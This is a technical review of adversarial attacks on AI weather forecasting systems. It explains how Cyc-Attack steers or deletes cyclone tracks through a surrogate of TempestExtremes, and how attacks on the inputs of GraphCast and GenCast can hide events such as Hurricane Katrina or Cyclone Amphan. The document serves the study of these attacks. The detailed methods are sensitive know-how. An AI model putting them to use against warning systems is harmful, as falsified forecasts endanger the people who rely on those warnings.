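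If the surrogate gives a marked target cell a probability of 0.9, the focal loss there is 0.001 and the cross-entropy is 0.105, or 100 times as much. Switching from focal loss to cross-entropy also raises the slope of the loss with respect to the network's raw score (its output before conversion to a probability) about 35-fold, from 0.003 to 0.1.

PGD uses only the sign of each wind value's slope, so multiplying every slope by 35 would have no effect. Each wind value affects the surrogate's output at many cells, whose slopes add up, and the mask changes how much each cell contributes to the total. If the target cell contributes 0.003 towards raising the wind and its neighbours contribute a combined 0.02 towards lowering it, PGD lowers the wind. The mask increases the target cell's contribution to 0.1, so PGD raises the wind instead.

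Deng and colleagues compute the mask from the surrogate's initial predictions, so it does not include errors the surrogate makes later, after the forecast has changed. The mask also cannot correct a surrogate whose gradient points the wrong way, and could make the search follow that gradient further. The ablation tests remove dilation and distance weighting but not the mask, so they do not show how much the mask contributes.

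Unlike BPDA, Cyc-Attack uses the surrogate on both the forward and backward passes. TempestExtremes supplies the training labels, the final scores and the original track used for the mask, but Cyc-Attack does not run it on the altered forecast during the search. An evaluator could do so every 100 steps to see whether the search has stalled, which would take less than a minute per attack at the speed estimated above.

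### What the copy leaves out

The surrogate processes each time step separately, so it cannot apply the rules that join candidates into a track. These rules also make its training labels inconsistent. In the earlier example of a deleted storm, 11 of the 12 weather maps stayed the same, but TempestExtremes' output changed at all 12 steps. If the training data included both versions, the surrogate's best prediction for those 11 maps would be an intermediate probability.

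This kind of conflict is probably common in the training data, because many weak storms come close to the wind rule's limit. Deng and colleagues' code recovers the wind, pressure and elevation values that StitchNodes needs for each location the surrogate detects. The joining rules can therefore run on the surrogate's output, but they do not contribute to the gradient.

A copy that processed the whole forecast could learn some of these rules, though it would need more memory and might work for only one forecast length. The learned tracker *ByteStorm* finds storm centres and then links them into tracks. But it uses vorticity and sea-level pressure, so it is an alternative to TempestExtremes rather than a copy. Its linking step would also block gradients if it makes hard choices.

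The training data may limit the surrogate further. The main text describes training on GraphCast forecasts, but the supplement describes training on ERA5 data. If the supplement is correct, the surrogate was trained on ERA5 maps but used to attack GraphCast forecasts. The 684 test maps also correspond to exactly 12 steps from each of 57 storms, a fifth of the 285 in TC1, which suggests that the surrogate was trained on many of the storms it later helped to attack. A real attacker could also train on the target storms, because TempestExtremes is free to run on any forecast, but the results may be better than they would be for a new storm.

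Neither kind of training data contains altered forecasts, which the surrogate has to process once the attack begins. Phan and colleagues had to retrain their copy on perturbed images to get useful gradients, and Deng and colleagues do not describe a similar step. Finding 81% of storm cells on normal maps therefore does not show that the surrogate's gradient is accurate. A test like the one in *DiffGR00T* would help, but TempestExtremes' yes-or-no output would usually stay the same after a small change to its input. An evaluator could instead measure the tracker's margins, such as the pressure rise around the storm, and check whether they move in the direction the surrogate predicts.

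## Keeping a change close to its target: distance weighting and regularisation

To move a storm, an attacker needs to alter the forecast at each time step both where the storm is and where the attacker wants it to be. Plain PGD alters the forecast almost everywhere. The sign function in its update turns every gradient value into +1, −1 or 0, so a wind value on the other side of the world with a negligible gradient changes as much as one at the centre of the storm. Cyc-Attack counters this with two weights based on distance from the storm tracks.

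### Why sign updates scatter changes

Values that the surrogate does not use, such as humidity, have a slope of exactly zero and do not change. Zero slopes are probably rare among the values it does use. *Sampling-based Fast Gradient Rescaling Method for Highly Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2022) observes that zero gradients are rare in image classifiers.

The slopes can differ greatly in size between cells. Suppose the surrogate gives a storm probability of 0.01 at a target cell and at a distant cell that should stay empty. The slope of the focal loss with respect to the network's raw score is about 1.06 in size at the target cell and 0.000003 at the empty one, a ratio of about 350,000. Focal loss is designed to produce such differences, but the sign function discards them. If each cell's wind affected only that cell's score, PGD would move the wind at both cells by a full step of 0.01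 standard deviations.

If the sign of a value's slope stays the same for all 1,000 steps, the value moves by 10 standard deviations, however small the slope is. If the sign is effectively random at each step, most of the moves cancel, but the value still ends up about 0.25 standard deviations from its start on average. If one standard deviation of sea-level pressure were 1,000 Pa, that would be 250 Pa, which is more than the 200 Pa rise required by the tracker's closed-contour test. PGD can therefore create stray storms far from the target.

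Cheng, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods*, measure how far the sign function turns a step away from the gradient. For D values with nonzero slopes g₁ to g_D, the angle θ between the gradient and its sign satisfies:

cos θ = (|g₁| + … + |g_D|) / (√D · √(g₁² + … + g_D²))

Their example has two slopes, 0.5 and 0.1. The sign function treats them as equal, which turns the step 33.7° away from the gradient. With many values, this angle θ can approach 90°. TempestExtremes uses 12.3 million values in a 38-step forecast. If 1,000 of them had equal slopes and the rest had negligible ones, cos θ would be about 0.009 and θ about 89.5°.

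The sign step is still a sensible choice when the budget limits only the largest change. In the two-value example, moving both values by 0.01 lowers the loss by about 0.006, while moving only the first lowers it by 0.005. Moving the second value as well doubles the total change for a small extra reduction in loss, but an infinity-norm budget doesn't limit the total.

Cheng and colleagues instead rescale the gradient, so that each step has the same length as a sign step but points in the gradient's direction. In untargeted black-box attacks on image classifiers, this outperformed sign-based methods by 9.5% on average. It would also barely change the values at unimportant locations, without needing to know where the target is. However, gradients are often so small that a tiny numerical error can greatly change the rescaled step, according to *Sampling-based Fast Gradient Rescaling Method for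 Highly Transferable Adversarial Attacks*. Cyc-Attack keeps the sign function and uses geography to decide how much the values at each location may change.

### Two weights based on distance

Let d be the distance along the Earth's surface from a grid cell to the nearest cell on the original or target track at the same time step. Deng and colleagues define two weights:

w_grad = exp(−d² / 2σ²)

w_reg = 1 − exp(−d² / 2σ²)

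Here σ sets how quickly the weights change with distance, and each weight can have its own σ. The first weight shrinks the PGD step:

Y′ ← Clip( Y′ − η · w_grad · sign(∇L) )

The second enters the loss as a penalty, with λ setting its strength:

L = L_focal + λ · Σ ( w_reg · (Y′ − Y) )²

L_focal is the focal loss described earlier, which compares the surrogate's output with the dilated target track. On either track, d is 0, so w_grad is 1 and w_reg is 0, and the forecast changes in full steps with no penalty. Far from both tracks, the steps shrink towards zero and the penalty approaches full strength.

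The table shows the effect of 1,000 steps of 0.01, assuming the same σ for both weights. The penalty column gives w_reg² because the loss squares the weight.

| Distance from the nearest track | w_grad | Largest possible change, in standard deviations | w_reg | Relative strength of the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| σ | 0.607 | 6.1 | 0.393 | 0.15 |
| 2σ | 0.135 | 1.35 | 0.865 | 0.75 |
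| 3σ | 0.011 | 0.11 | 0.989 | 0.98 |

Cyc-Attack's stated budget of 10 has no effect, but w_grad acts as a budget that shrinks with distance.

An earlier version of the paper measured d only from the target track. That would make it hard to remove the original storm once the two tracks had separated. If the original storm were 3σ from the target track, values there could change by at most 0.11 standard deviations, which may not be enough to push a strong storm below the tracker's thresholds.

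The weights allow large changes near the tracks, and the attack seems to depend on these changes. In tests on the ten major storms, published with the earlier version, reducing the budget from 10 to 2.5 lowered the share of target locations hit only slightly, from 56% to 52%, but a budget of 1 lowered it to 36%. Placing a storm therefore often requires changing some nearby value by more than one standard deviation. The average change over the whole forecast stays tiny because few cells lie near the tracks.

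*Forecasting Fails* uses a stricter method, called WAAPO, to confine changes to a forecast model's input. After every step, WAAPO sets the perturbation to zero outside a chosen region and in every variable the attacker does not want to alter. This is like using a weight of 1 inside the region and 0 outside. It can leave a visible edge, so WAAPO adds a penalty when a field's total variation, a measure of how much neighbouring values differ, exceeds a set limit. The published maps made without that penalty show a clear patch over the target area.

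Gaussian weights have no sharp edge, but they can still allow a steep perturbation. With σ equal to two grid cells, the largest permitted perturbation falls by up to about 3 standard deviations from one cell to the next. A wider σ would make the perturbation smoother but alter more of the map.

### When the penalty has an effect

The penalty's gradient is added to the gradient of the attack loss, and the sign function then keeps only the sign of the sum. The penalty therefore does not make the steps smaller, and it has an effect only where its gradient is large enough to reverse that sign.

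For one value, the slope of the penalty is 2λ · w_reg² · (Y′ − Y). The slope is zero at the start, when Y′ equals Y, so the penalty cannot prevent the first step. As Y′ moves away from Y, the slope grows until it exceeds the slope of the attack loss. Y′ then oscillates around the point where the two slopes balance. With λ = 0.001 (an invented figure) and a distance of 2σ, the balance points are as follows.

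| Size of the attack loss's slope | Change at which the penalty balances it | Result after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.067 | stays near 0.067 |
| 0.001 | 0.67 | stays near 0.67 |
| 0.01 | 6.7 | can reach 1.35 without being reversed |

In the last row, w_grad stops the value from exceeding 1.35, so the penalty never changes its direction. In the other rows, a slope ten times as large gives a change ten times as large. So the penalty restores some of the information about the slope's size that the sign function discards, but only for values that reach their balance point within 1,000 steps.

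The penalty alone would probably not produce perturbations as small as Cyc-Attack's. Without w_grad, even a value with a negligible slope could move back and forth by a full step of 0.01, which is 25 times the published average of 0.0004. The smaller steps far from the tracks therefore probably explain much of the low average, while the penalty may matter most at around 1σ to 2σ, where sizeable changes are still possible.

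### Results without the weights

Deng and colleagues also tested Cyc-Attack without the distance weights and without kernel dilation. The table compares these versions with the full method and the three baselines.

| Method | DR on TC1 | FAR on TC1 | Closeness on TC1 | DR on TC2 | FAR on TC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyc-Attack | 0.557 | 0.054 | 0.0004 | 0.750 | 0.083 |
| Without distance weights | 0.066 | 0.528 | 0.185 | 0.028 | 0.890 |
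| Without dilation | 0.280 | 0.093 | below 0.0004 | 0.500 | 0.208 |
| ALA | 0.320 | 0.139 | 0.046 | 0.222 | 0.593 |
| AOWF | 0.298 | 0.153 | 0.045 | 0.100 | 0.700 |
| TAAOWPF | 0.104 | 0.599 | 0.175 | 0.021 | 0.880 |

Removing the distance weights made the average perturbation on TC1 more than 450 times as large and eliminated most of the attack's successes. The smallest whole numbers that fit the TC1 rates are 7 correct tracks out of 106 reported without the weights, compared with 83 out of 149 for the full method.

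On TC2, the drop in DR overstates the loss of correct tracks. The version without weights produced about 18 tracks per storm (roughly 180 in total), so a DR of 0.028 corresponds to about five correct tracks. The full method's rates are consistent with nine correct tracks out of 12. Without the weights, the number of correct tracks therefore fell by almost half, while the number of reported tracks grew about 15-fold.

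Stray lows can also spoil a correct track. DetectNodes discards the intended storm if a deeper stray low lies within 6° of it, and StitchNodes can connect the intended storm to a stray low at the next time step.

Deng and colleagues removed both weights together, so their separate effects are unknown. Two more runs, each keeping only one of the weights, would distinguish the effects.

Without the weights, Cyc-Attack is PGD with dilation and the calibration mask. Its results then resemble those of TAAOWPF, which is plain PGD, except that its DR on TC1 is even lower. Dilation and the mask therefore do little for PGD unless something confines its changes. The weights also need dilation, because removing it halves DR on TC1 and raises FAR on both datasets.

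### How the earlier attacks limit their changes

ALA and AOWF have no distance weights, but their perturbations are only about a quarter as large as TAAOWPF's, probably because of their update rules.

ALA uses the Adam optimiser, which divides a running average of each value's gradient by a running measure of that gradient's size. If the gradient shrinks as the attack succeeds, the measure still reflects the earlier, larger gradients, so the steps get smaller, whereas sign steps stay the same size. However, Adam scales each value's step using only that value's own gradients, so a distant value with a small but steady gradient can still move at nearly full speed.

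AOWF reduces the step size during the attack along a cosine curve. If the step size falls from its full value to zero, a value can move only half as far as with constant steps. The small steps at the end also reduce any remaining back-and-forth movement.

Neither update rule depends on where the target is, and both methods produced many false tracks in the longer forecasts of TC2. The published tests do not combine Adam with distance weights, so they do not show whether sign updates are still the best choice when the weights confine the changes. Testing an attack with Adam's updates and Cyc-Attack's weights would help show this.

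### Why wide dilation causes zigzags

Dilation spreads each target cell into a disc, which helps the surrogate's gradient guide the attack. But it also allows the new storm's pressure minimum to form anywhere in the disc. The minimum's position can differ between time steps, and StitchNodes still joins the positions if they are close enough.

Suppose the target moves 1° east per step, and the minimum alternates between the northern and southern edges of the disc. With a radius of 1°, the storm moves 2.2° per step instead of 1°, and turns by about 127° each time. With a radius of 2°, it moves 4.1° and turns by about 152°. Both distances are below StitchNodes' limit of 8°, so the tracker accepts a path that no real storm would follow. This is the most extreme case for each radius, because cells at the edge of the disc have lower target values than those in the centre.

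A radius of 5° could also lead the tracker to report an extra storm, because two minima in the same disc can be more than 6° apart, and DetectNodes can then keep both. In a disc with a radius of 2°, the minima are at most 4° apart, so DetectNodes would keep only the deeper one. This is consistent with the maps from Deng and colleagues' tests with radii of 1, 2 and 5, in which larger radii gave more pronounced zigzags and, to some extent, more false tracks.

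The distance weights reduce this problem but do not remove it. They favour the centre of the disc because they are based on distance from the undilated target. But with a wide σ, the weights at the centre and the edge differ little. The zigzags in the published examples appeared even with the weights applied.

### Penalising wavelet components instead of distance

FABLE, the earlier method from the same research group, limits changes according to their pattern rather than their location. It alters the input to a weather model, while Cyc-Attack alters the output, so their error figures are not directly comparable. FABLE first divides the input into components with a Haar wavelet transform. For two neighbouring values x₁ and x₂, the components are:

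C_low = (x₁ + x₂) / √2

C_high = (x₁ − x₂) / √2

If the values are 1.2 and 1.0, increasing C_high by 0.1 changes them to about 1.27 and 0.93. Their average is still 1.1. Increasing C_low by 0.1 instead raises both values by about 0.07.

FABLE applies this transform across time, latitude and longitude, which gives eight components. The penalty weight is 0.8 for components with fine detail in one dimension, 0.5 for those with fine detail in two and 0.2 for the one with fine detail in all three. The lower weights on finer detail favour changes that alternate between neighbouring points over changes that shift a whole area.

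The paper is unclear about whether FABLE changes the eighth component, which contains only averages. Deng, Galib and colleagues leave it out of the penalty because even minor changes to it can alter the whole series, but leaving it out would let it change without penalty. Another passage implies that FABLE does not perturb this component, while the printed algorithm updates it.

The next table compares FABLE with ALA, the strongest of the older attacks in most of these tests. The errors and closeness are measured as in the earlier FABLE results, and the last two columns show how much each attack changed the correlations in the input. Lower numbers are better for the attacker in every column.

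| Data | Method | Error inside target | Error outside | Closeness | Change in spatial correlation | Change in temporal correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North American temperature | FABLE | 0.375 | 1.31 | 0.0140 | 0.062 | 0.029 |
| | ALA | 0.363 | 2.40 | 0.0149 | 0.046 | 0.035 |
| North American precipitation | FABLE | 69.4 | 60.9 | 0.045 | 0.019 | 0.027 |
| | ALA | 63.0 | 146.8 | 0.126 | 0.035 | 0.052 |
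| Global temperature | FABLE | 3.05 | 21.6 | 0.0087 | 0.0018 | 0.029 |
| | ALA | 0.63 | 14.5 | 0.0207 | 0.0019 | 0.074 |
| Global solar radiation | FABLE | 3.87 | 34.1 | 0.0024 | 0.0003 | 0.022 |
| | ALA | 1.52 | 40.4 | 0.0050 | 0.0004 | 0.021 |

The errors are sums, and the target covers one location in the North American data and nine in the global data, so errors can be compared only within a dataset. In all four cases, FABLE needed a smaller perturbation than ALA but ended further from the target. FABLE disturbed the rest of the forecast less in three cases, but ALA had the lower error outside the target for global temperature. The paper's statement that FABLE consistently keeps this error smaller is therefore too strong.

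The spatial test uses Moran's I, which is high when nearby places tend to differ from the map's average in the same direction. The reported figure is the average difference between Moran's I before and after the attack. The temporal test compares each location's series with delayed copies of itself, before and after the attack. On each test, FABLE preserved correlation better than ALA in three of four cases.

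These tests average over a map or a period, so a small patch of odd values may barely affect them. They suit FABLE's spread-out changes better than Cyc-Attack's concentrated ones.

Deng, Galib and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to prefer changes in fine detail. They prove that altering the fine detail of a one-dimensional series can disturb its temporal correlation no more, in the worst case, than altering the averages under the same limit on the changes. The proof assumes that the averages make up the larger part of the series. It compares only worst cases, so it does not guarantee that every fine-detail change disturbs the correlation less.

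### The cost of a stronger penalty

Deng, Galib and colleagues varied the strength of FABLE's penalty on the North American temperature data.

| λ | Error inside target | Error outside | Closeness | Change in spatial correlation | Change in temporal correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.379 | 1.36 | 0.0301 | 0.146 | 0.050 |
| 0.000001 | 0.393 | 1.36 | 0.0135 | 0.064 | 0.026 |
| 0.00001 | 0.459 | 1.17 | 0.0025 | 0.008 | 0.006 |
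| 0.0001 | 0.575 | 1.44 | 0.0006 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 0.001 | 2.05 | 4.29 | 0.0004 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |

FABLE's outside error was already well below ALA's 2.40 with no penalty, and the default setting of λ = 0.000001 barely changed it. The penalty made the perturbation smaller and preserved the correlations better, but something else kept the rest of the forecast stable, perhaps optimising the wavelet components instead of the raw values.

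The default is not clearly the best choice either. Raising λ to 0.00001 increased the error inside the target by 17%, but reduced the error outside it by 14% and made the perturbation less than a fifth as large.

At the strongest setting, the attack largely failed. Its error inside the target was 2.05, close to the 2.22 for random noise in the main comparison. More surprisingly, the error outside the target tripled between the last two rows even though the perturbation became smaller. This may be because FABLE can change the component that contains only averages without a penalty. A large λ would then push the attack towards small shifts over wide areas, which could affect the forecast in many places.

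### Hiding pedestrians while preserving the background

Research on camera images had dealt with collateral changes years earlier. In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation* (2017), Metzen, Kumar and colleagues attacked a network that labels each pixel of a street scene as road, building, person and so on. They tried to remove every pedestrian from the output while leaving the other labels unchanged.

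Metzen and colleagues built the target by replacing the label of each pedestrian pixel with that of the nearest background pixel. They then searched for one noise pattern that would work on many images. Because pedestrians occupy few pixels, an unweighted loss depends mostly on the background. They therefore multiplied the loss on pedestrian pixels by ω and the loss on background pixels by 1 − ω.

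| ω | Pedestrian pixels hidden | Background pixels preserved |
|---|---|---|
| No weighting | 41% | 96% |
| 0.9 | 70% | 94% |
| 0.99 | 83% | 91% |
| 0.999 | 88% | 89% |
| 0.9999 | 92% | 86% |

Hiding more pedestrians changed more of the background labels. In a 1024 by 512 image, getting 14% of the background labels wrong could mean more than 70,000 wrong pixels, and Metzen and colleagues acknowledge that a person looking closely would probably become suspicious. Much of this error came from using the same perturbation for every image. Perturbations made for individual images hid the pedestrians and preserved the background almost perfectly.

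Metzen and colleagues also set the loss to zero for any pixel that already had its target label with more than 75% confidence, because making those pixels more certain could interfere with changing the wrong ones. Cyc-Attack's calibration mask instead increases the loss for some cells where the surrogate already gives the desired output. The difference makes sense because Metzen and colleagues computed gradients through the network they were attacking, so its output was the actual result, whereas the surrogate's output may differ from the tracker's.

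The background term in Metzen and colleagues' loss preserves the network's decisions, even though the noise can cover the whole image. Cyc-Attack's distance weights instead preserve the forecast, and only its surrogate loss takes account of the decisions.

### Small changes to the forecast and to the decisions

A small collateral change in the forecast can cause a large change in the storm tracks. In the earlier example, a change of 0.2 m/s in one wind value was enough to delete a storm's entire track. If one standard deviation of wind speed is 5 m/s, Cyc-Attack's weights allow a change of up to 0.55 m/s even at 3σ from the nearest track.

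A storm can disappear without any change at its own location if the attacker's new storm is deeper and stays within 6° of it for enough time steps.

A large average change in the forecast can also leave the detector's output unchanged. Changing humidity by one standard deviation at all 13 levels, everywhere on Earth, would give an average change of 13/83, or about 0.157, across GraphCast's forecast values. This is almost as large as the perturbation from Cyc-Attack without distance weights, but TempestExtremes would report the same tracks because it doesn't use humidity.

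Without dilation, Cyc-Attack made smaller changes to the forecasts but had a higher false alarm rate. When Metzen and colleagues raised their noise limit from 5 to 20 brightness levels, their attack preserved 87% of background labels on new images, up from 85%, and hid 93% of pedestrian pixels, up from 81%. The higher limit made it easier to achieve both aims.

The distance weights may also fail to protect storms that the attacker wants to leave alone. The target map includes those storms, and the formula in the earlier version of the paper counts every storm cell in it as part of a target track, so their cells would receive full steps and no penalty. The surrogate may already detect these storms correctly, which makes the loss there small, but the sign function makes the step size independent of the loss. The attack could therefore keep strengthening them.

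## Acting through the upstream model instead of on its output

An attacker who edits a forecast directly can change the wind at one place and time without changing anything else. Distance weights use this freedom to confine the changes to the area around the tracks. An attacker who alters GraphCast's input has much less control, because GraphCast computes every value in the forecast, and a change at one point in the input can affect the forecast weather in many places for days.

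### Forecasts that no input can produce

A 38-step forecast contains about 204 million values, and someone editing it directly can change each one separately. Someone who instead alters GraphCast's two input states controls only about 10.8 million values, from which GraphCast computes the forecast, so most edited forecasts have no input that would produce them. Even the 12.3 million forecast values that TempestExtremes uses outnumber the input values.

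The problem is easier to see in a toy model that multiplies one number, x, by 0.8 at each of two forecast steps. An attacker wants to lower the second forecast to 0.20 without changing the first.

| | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|
| Original forecast (x = 1.00) | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Edited forecast | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Closest forecast from any input (x = 0.73) | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Closest forecast if x can change by at most 0.10 (x = 0.90) | 0.72 | 0.58 |

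No value of x gives the edited forecast, because the second step is always 0.8 times the first. The closest match by squared error gets both steps wrong. With a budget of 0.10, the forecast stays even further from the target.

GraphCast's restrictions come from its training data, in which storms mostly drift with the surrounding winds. The Cyc-Attack target tracks don't depend on those winds, so an attacker who changes GraphCast's input may have to alter the winds over a wide area to make a storm follow a target track.

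### Three stages

Deng and colleagues split the search into three stages. They first edit the forecast directly, as in the earlier experiments, until the surrogate detects the storm on the target track. They then look for an input that makes GraphCast produce a forecast close to the edited one. Finally, they adjust that input based on the resulting storm track, using the surrogate in place of TempestExtremes.

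The toy model shows why the last stage is useful. Suppose the downstream stage reports a storm whenever the second step is at least 0.30, and the attacker wants no storm reported. The closest match to the edited forecast has a second step of 0.47, so the attack fails. An input of 0.46 produces a forecast of 0.37 and 0.29, which matches the edited forecast less closely but prevents the storm report. An attacker who cares only about the decision should prefer that input.

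An earlier version of the paper tested the two goals separately on one hurricane, which it calls Delta, although the dates (26 October to 5 November 2020) fit Hurricane Zeta. Searching with only the surrogate's decision removed the original track but didn't produce a new one. Searching with only the distance from the edited forecast produced the first few steps of the target track but left part of the original.

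The first result fits the tracker's rules, which make a storm easier to delete than to create. The edited forecast probably helps create a storm because it specifies the pressure, wind and thickness that the new storm needs at each step.

Using both goals together worked better, but the new track matched the target for only the first two steps, then turned back towards the original storm's final direction. The forecast also changed in places that the attacker had no reason to alter. The largest wind changes covered the Gulf of Mexico and nearby parts of the Caribbean, and the pressure changes were more scattered than in the edited forecast.

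### Results through GraphCast

The three-stage version did better. The table compares it with direct editing on the ten major storms. The last column gives the smallest whole numbers that fit both rates, assuming again that the rates are shares of the tracks TempestExtremes reported.

| What the attacker alters | DR | FAR | Counts that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCast's forecast | 0.750 | 0.083 | 9 and 1 of 12 |
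| GraphCast's input | 0.647 | 0.235 | 11 and 4 of 17 |

If these counts are right, altering the input produced two more correct tracks than editing the forecast. DR fell only because TempestExtremes reported five more tracks, three of them false alarms. The counts are too small to show a real difference. Fisher's exact test gives p-values of about 0.69 for the correct tracks and 0.37 for the false alarms.

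The location rates show a clearer gap, although the published table contains an error. It lists Cyc-Attack as hitting 0.0120 of target locations and missing 0.6202, but the two shares should add up to 1. ALA, the Adam-based attack, missed 0.9880, which leaves exactly 0.0120 for its hits, so the table probably repeats ALA's hit rate in Cyc-Attack's row. Cyc-Attack's hit rate would then be 0.3798, compared with 0.0120 for ALA.

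On this reading, Cyc-Attack hit 38% of the target locations through GraphCast, compared with about 56% when it edited the forecast, which supports the view that the upstream route is harder. ALA, which was designed only to edit forecasts, hit about 1% through GraphCast. This suggests that such an attack can fail almost completely when the altered data has to pass through GraphCast before reaching the tracker.

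The changes to the input could be large, because the budget allowed any value to move by up to 3 standard deviations. For wind speed, that is 15 m/s if one standard deviation is 5 m/s, as in an earlier example. The actual changes may have been smaller than the budget allowed, but some of the altered geopotential values fell outside the observed range. Geopotential is roughly the height of a pressure level multiplied by gravity, and the tracker's warm-core test depends on it. One possible reason is that pressure levels in the upper atmosphere are already highest over the tropics. If the standard deviation describes variation over the whole globe, raising a tropical value by even one or two standard deviations could take it beyond anything observed.

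### How far Hurricane Zeta could move

Deng and colleagues also varied how far the target track lay from Hurricane Zeta's original track.

| Approximate distance of the target | DR |
|---|---|
| 755 km | 0 |
| 480 km | 0 |
| 240 km | 1 |
| 180 km | 1 |

The limit for this storm therefore lies between 240 and 480 km. Four targets for one hurricane are too few to tell whether other hurricanes have a similar limit, or whether it depends more on the distance or on the winds along the way.

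The success at 180 km may mean little if the matching radius is 2° (about 220 km) rather than 1° (about 110 km). Suppose the original and target tracks start together and separate steadily, with an average gap of 180 km. The gap then grows from zero to 360 km, and about 61% of the original track's locations are within 220 km of the target, so the original track would count as a hit under the 2° definition without any attack. Only about 31% would match under the 1° definition, so the attack would have to move the predicted storm. At an average gap of 240 km, the unaltered track would fall short under both definitions, though only narrowly under the 2° one. Scoring the unaltered forecast against each target would show whether it already counts as a hit.

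The attack could also remove Zeta's track entirely. This is probably the more serious result for a warning service, because the attacker doesn't need to control where the track goes.

### Tiny changes to GenCast's input

In *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025) also attacked a weather model's input, but with far smaller changes. Their target, Google DeepMind's GenCast, makes each forecast step by starting from random noise and removing it in stages. Different starting noise gives a different forecast, so a perturbation that works on one run may fail on the next. The researchers therefore measured the median effect over five forecasts.

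They set the budget relative to the background error, which is the difference between a short forecast and the state that meteorologists later estimate from observations. For each variable, the perturbation had to average zero over the globe, with a standard deviation of at most 0.25% of the background error's. They chose this figure to represent the influence of one satellite among about 100, each of which would contribute roughly 1% of the total observation error on average.

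The attack can change every variable at every grid point, and the percentage limits the size of the changes, so the paper's summary is misleading when it says the attack changes less than 0.1% of the measurements. The definition of the budget is also somewhat unclear. If 0.25% is the increase in the total noise, the perturbation's own standard deviation is about 7% of the background error's, because independent errors add as squares (√(1.0025² − 1) ≈ 0.07). Under either reading, the budget is far stricter than one of 3 standard deviations of the weather itself.

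The test used 100 cities, drawn at random from the world's 1,000 most populous urban centres, with a random date in 2022 for each. The attack altered the weather states two days, or four GenCast steps, before the target time. The table shows the average increase at the full budget and the noise needed to reach an extreme-weather threshold based on the top 1% of yearly maximum deviations.

| Variable | Average increase at 0.25% noise | Noise needed to reach the threshold |
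|---|---|---|
| Wind speed | 30.7 m/s | about 0.08% |
| Temperature | 24.6°C | about 0.08% |
| Rain in 12 hours | 221 mm | below 0.05% |

An increase of 30.7 m/s in sustained wind is about 111 km/h. Small changes to the input can have an effect this large partly because there are so many of them. GenCast's two input states contain more than 10 million values. In the earlier example of a score that sums its inputs, well-chosen changes to 10 million values would shift the score about 3,000 times as much as random changes of the same size.

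Two older attacks on diffusion models, the family GenCast belongs to, estimate the gradient from a single noise level, and neither reached the thresholds for wind or rain. Imgrund and colleagues combined a high noise level with a low one. When they went back to the simpler estimate, the induced change in rain fell to 34% of its full size. A weather model that withstands a weak attack may therefore still be vulnerable to one that approximates the model's calculations better.

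TempestExtremes does not report a cyclone based only on strong wind at one grid point, so these false extremes might never appear as a storm track. This helps explain why Cyc-Attack can need a much looser budget and still fail at 480 km. Its target is a whole track lasting up to nine and a half days, whereas the city tests needed one extreme value after two days. Cyc-Attack also concentrates its changes near the tracks, while the GenCast attack can make changes anywhere on the globe. The two studies also tested different models, so the gap between their budgets does not show that GenCast is less robust than GraphCast.

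### Hiding real events

Imgrund and colleagues also tried to hide three real disasters by altering the weather data two and a half days before each one's peak. For Hurricane Katrina in 2005, they lowered the forecast wind where the storm was due to make landfall and raised it at another location. The forecast path moved away from New Orleans and towards that location. They traced the path by following the lowest pressure, which always gives a position, so the result does not show whether TempestExtremes would have detected the altered storm.

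For Cyclone Amphan in 2020, the attack removed all the forecast rain from the target region. The intermediate forecast steps looked plausible, with the storm raining over the ocean and weakening before it reached land. A forecaster who checked these steps would have had no obvious reason for suspicion.

The attack on the 2006 heat wave shows how little control the attacker has over changes outside the target region. The target region covered only the eastern part of the heat wave, but the extreme temperatures disappeared from neighbouring areas too. Around the North Sea, forecast temperatures fell to between 5 and 10°C, which is unnaturally cold for a European summer. Imgrund and colleagues suggest that aiming for a particular temperature, instead of the lowest possible one, would reduce the overshoot. This might not stop the effect from spreading, because GenCast may be unable to produce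 a forecast with only half a heat wave.

### Realistic tracks with unrealistic storms

Both attacks used a one-degree grid, which is too coarse to show much of a storm's inner structure. In *Exploring Adversarial Attacks in AI Weather Models*, Froelich and Engelke (2026) used the operational version of GraphCast, which has a 0.25° grid (about 28 km). They wanted to generate detailed artificial cyclones for research, so making the storms realistic mattered as much as getting the track right.

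Standard attacks on the starting weather could control the tracks, but the altered forecasts had unrealistic gradients (rates of change from place to place) of temperature, geopotential and wind. Learned weather models already tend to blur such detail because the usual training loss gives little weight to small features, and the attacks made the blurring worse. The same happened with a version of GraphCast that other researchers had retrained to produce sharper forecasts.

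Froelich and Engelke give no measurements in their conference abstract, so it is hard to judge how visible the blurring would be to a forecaster. It could also affect the tracker's decision, because a blurred storm has weaker winds and a smaller pressure rise around its centre, which brings it closer to TempestExtremes' thresholds. The tracker could then record no track even if an attacker had steered the low to the right place.

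### From observations to the model's input

Each of these attacks alters the gridded weather state itself, which an outsider normally cannot do. Weather services estimate that state by data assimilation, which combines observations from satellites, ground stations, balloons, aircraft and ships with a short forecast from the previous state. Assimilation gives less weight to sources with larger expected errors.

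In the simplest case, the weight of each source is one divided by its error variance. Suppose a short forecast gives 20°C with a standard error of 1°C, and a thermometer with a standard error of 2°C reads 24°C because someone has tampered with it. The weights are 1 and 0.25, so the combined estimate is:

(1 × 20 + 0.25 × 24) / 1.25 = 20.8°C

If ten other thermometers of the same quality all read 20°C, the estimate falls to about 20.3°C. To raise it to 20.8°C again, the false reading would have to be 32°C. Weather services would probably reject that reading in quality control, because they compare each reading with nearby ones and with their best existing estimate.

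Assimilation acts as another stage at the front of the cascade. If a is the assimilation step and O the observations, the whole system computes g(f(a(O))). This adds a second reachability problem. The GenCast attack requires a particular small change in each variable at each grid point and height. Assimilation usually spreads the influence of one observation over neighbouring points and related variables, so an attacker may be unable to find false observations that produce the required pattern. If the pattern is wrong, the perturbation starts to behave like random noise of the same size and loses much of its effect.

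Imgrund and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker controls only the observations. They argue that their noise limit keeps the attack realistic because it is meant to understate what one satellite could contribute. The limit addresses the size of the changes, but not whether false satellite data could produce the right pattern. Imgrund and colleagues also expect future weather models to learn assimilation as part of the same network. An attacker could then compute gradients for the observations directly, which would remove much of the difficulty of producing that pattern.

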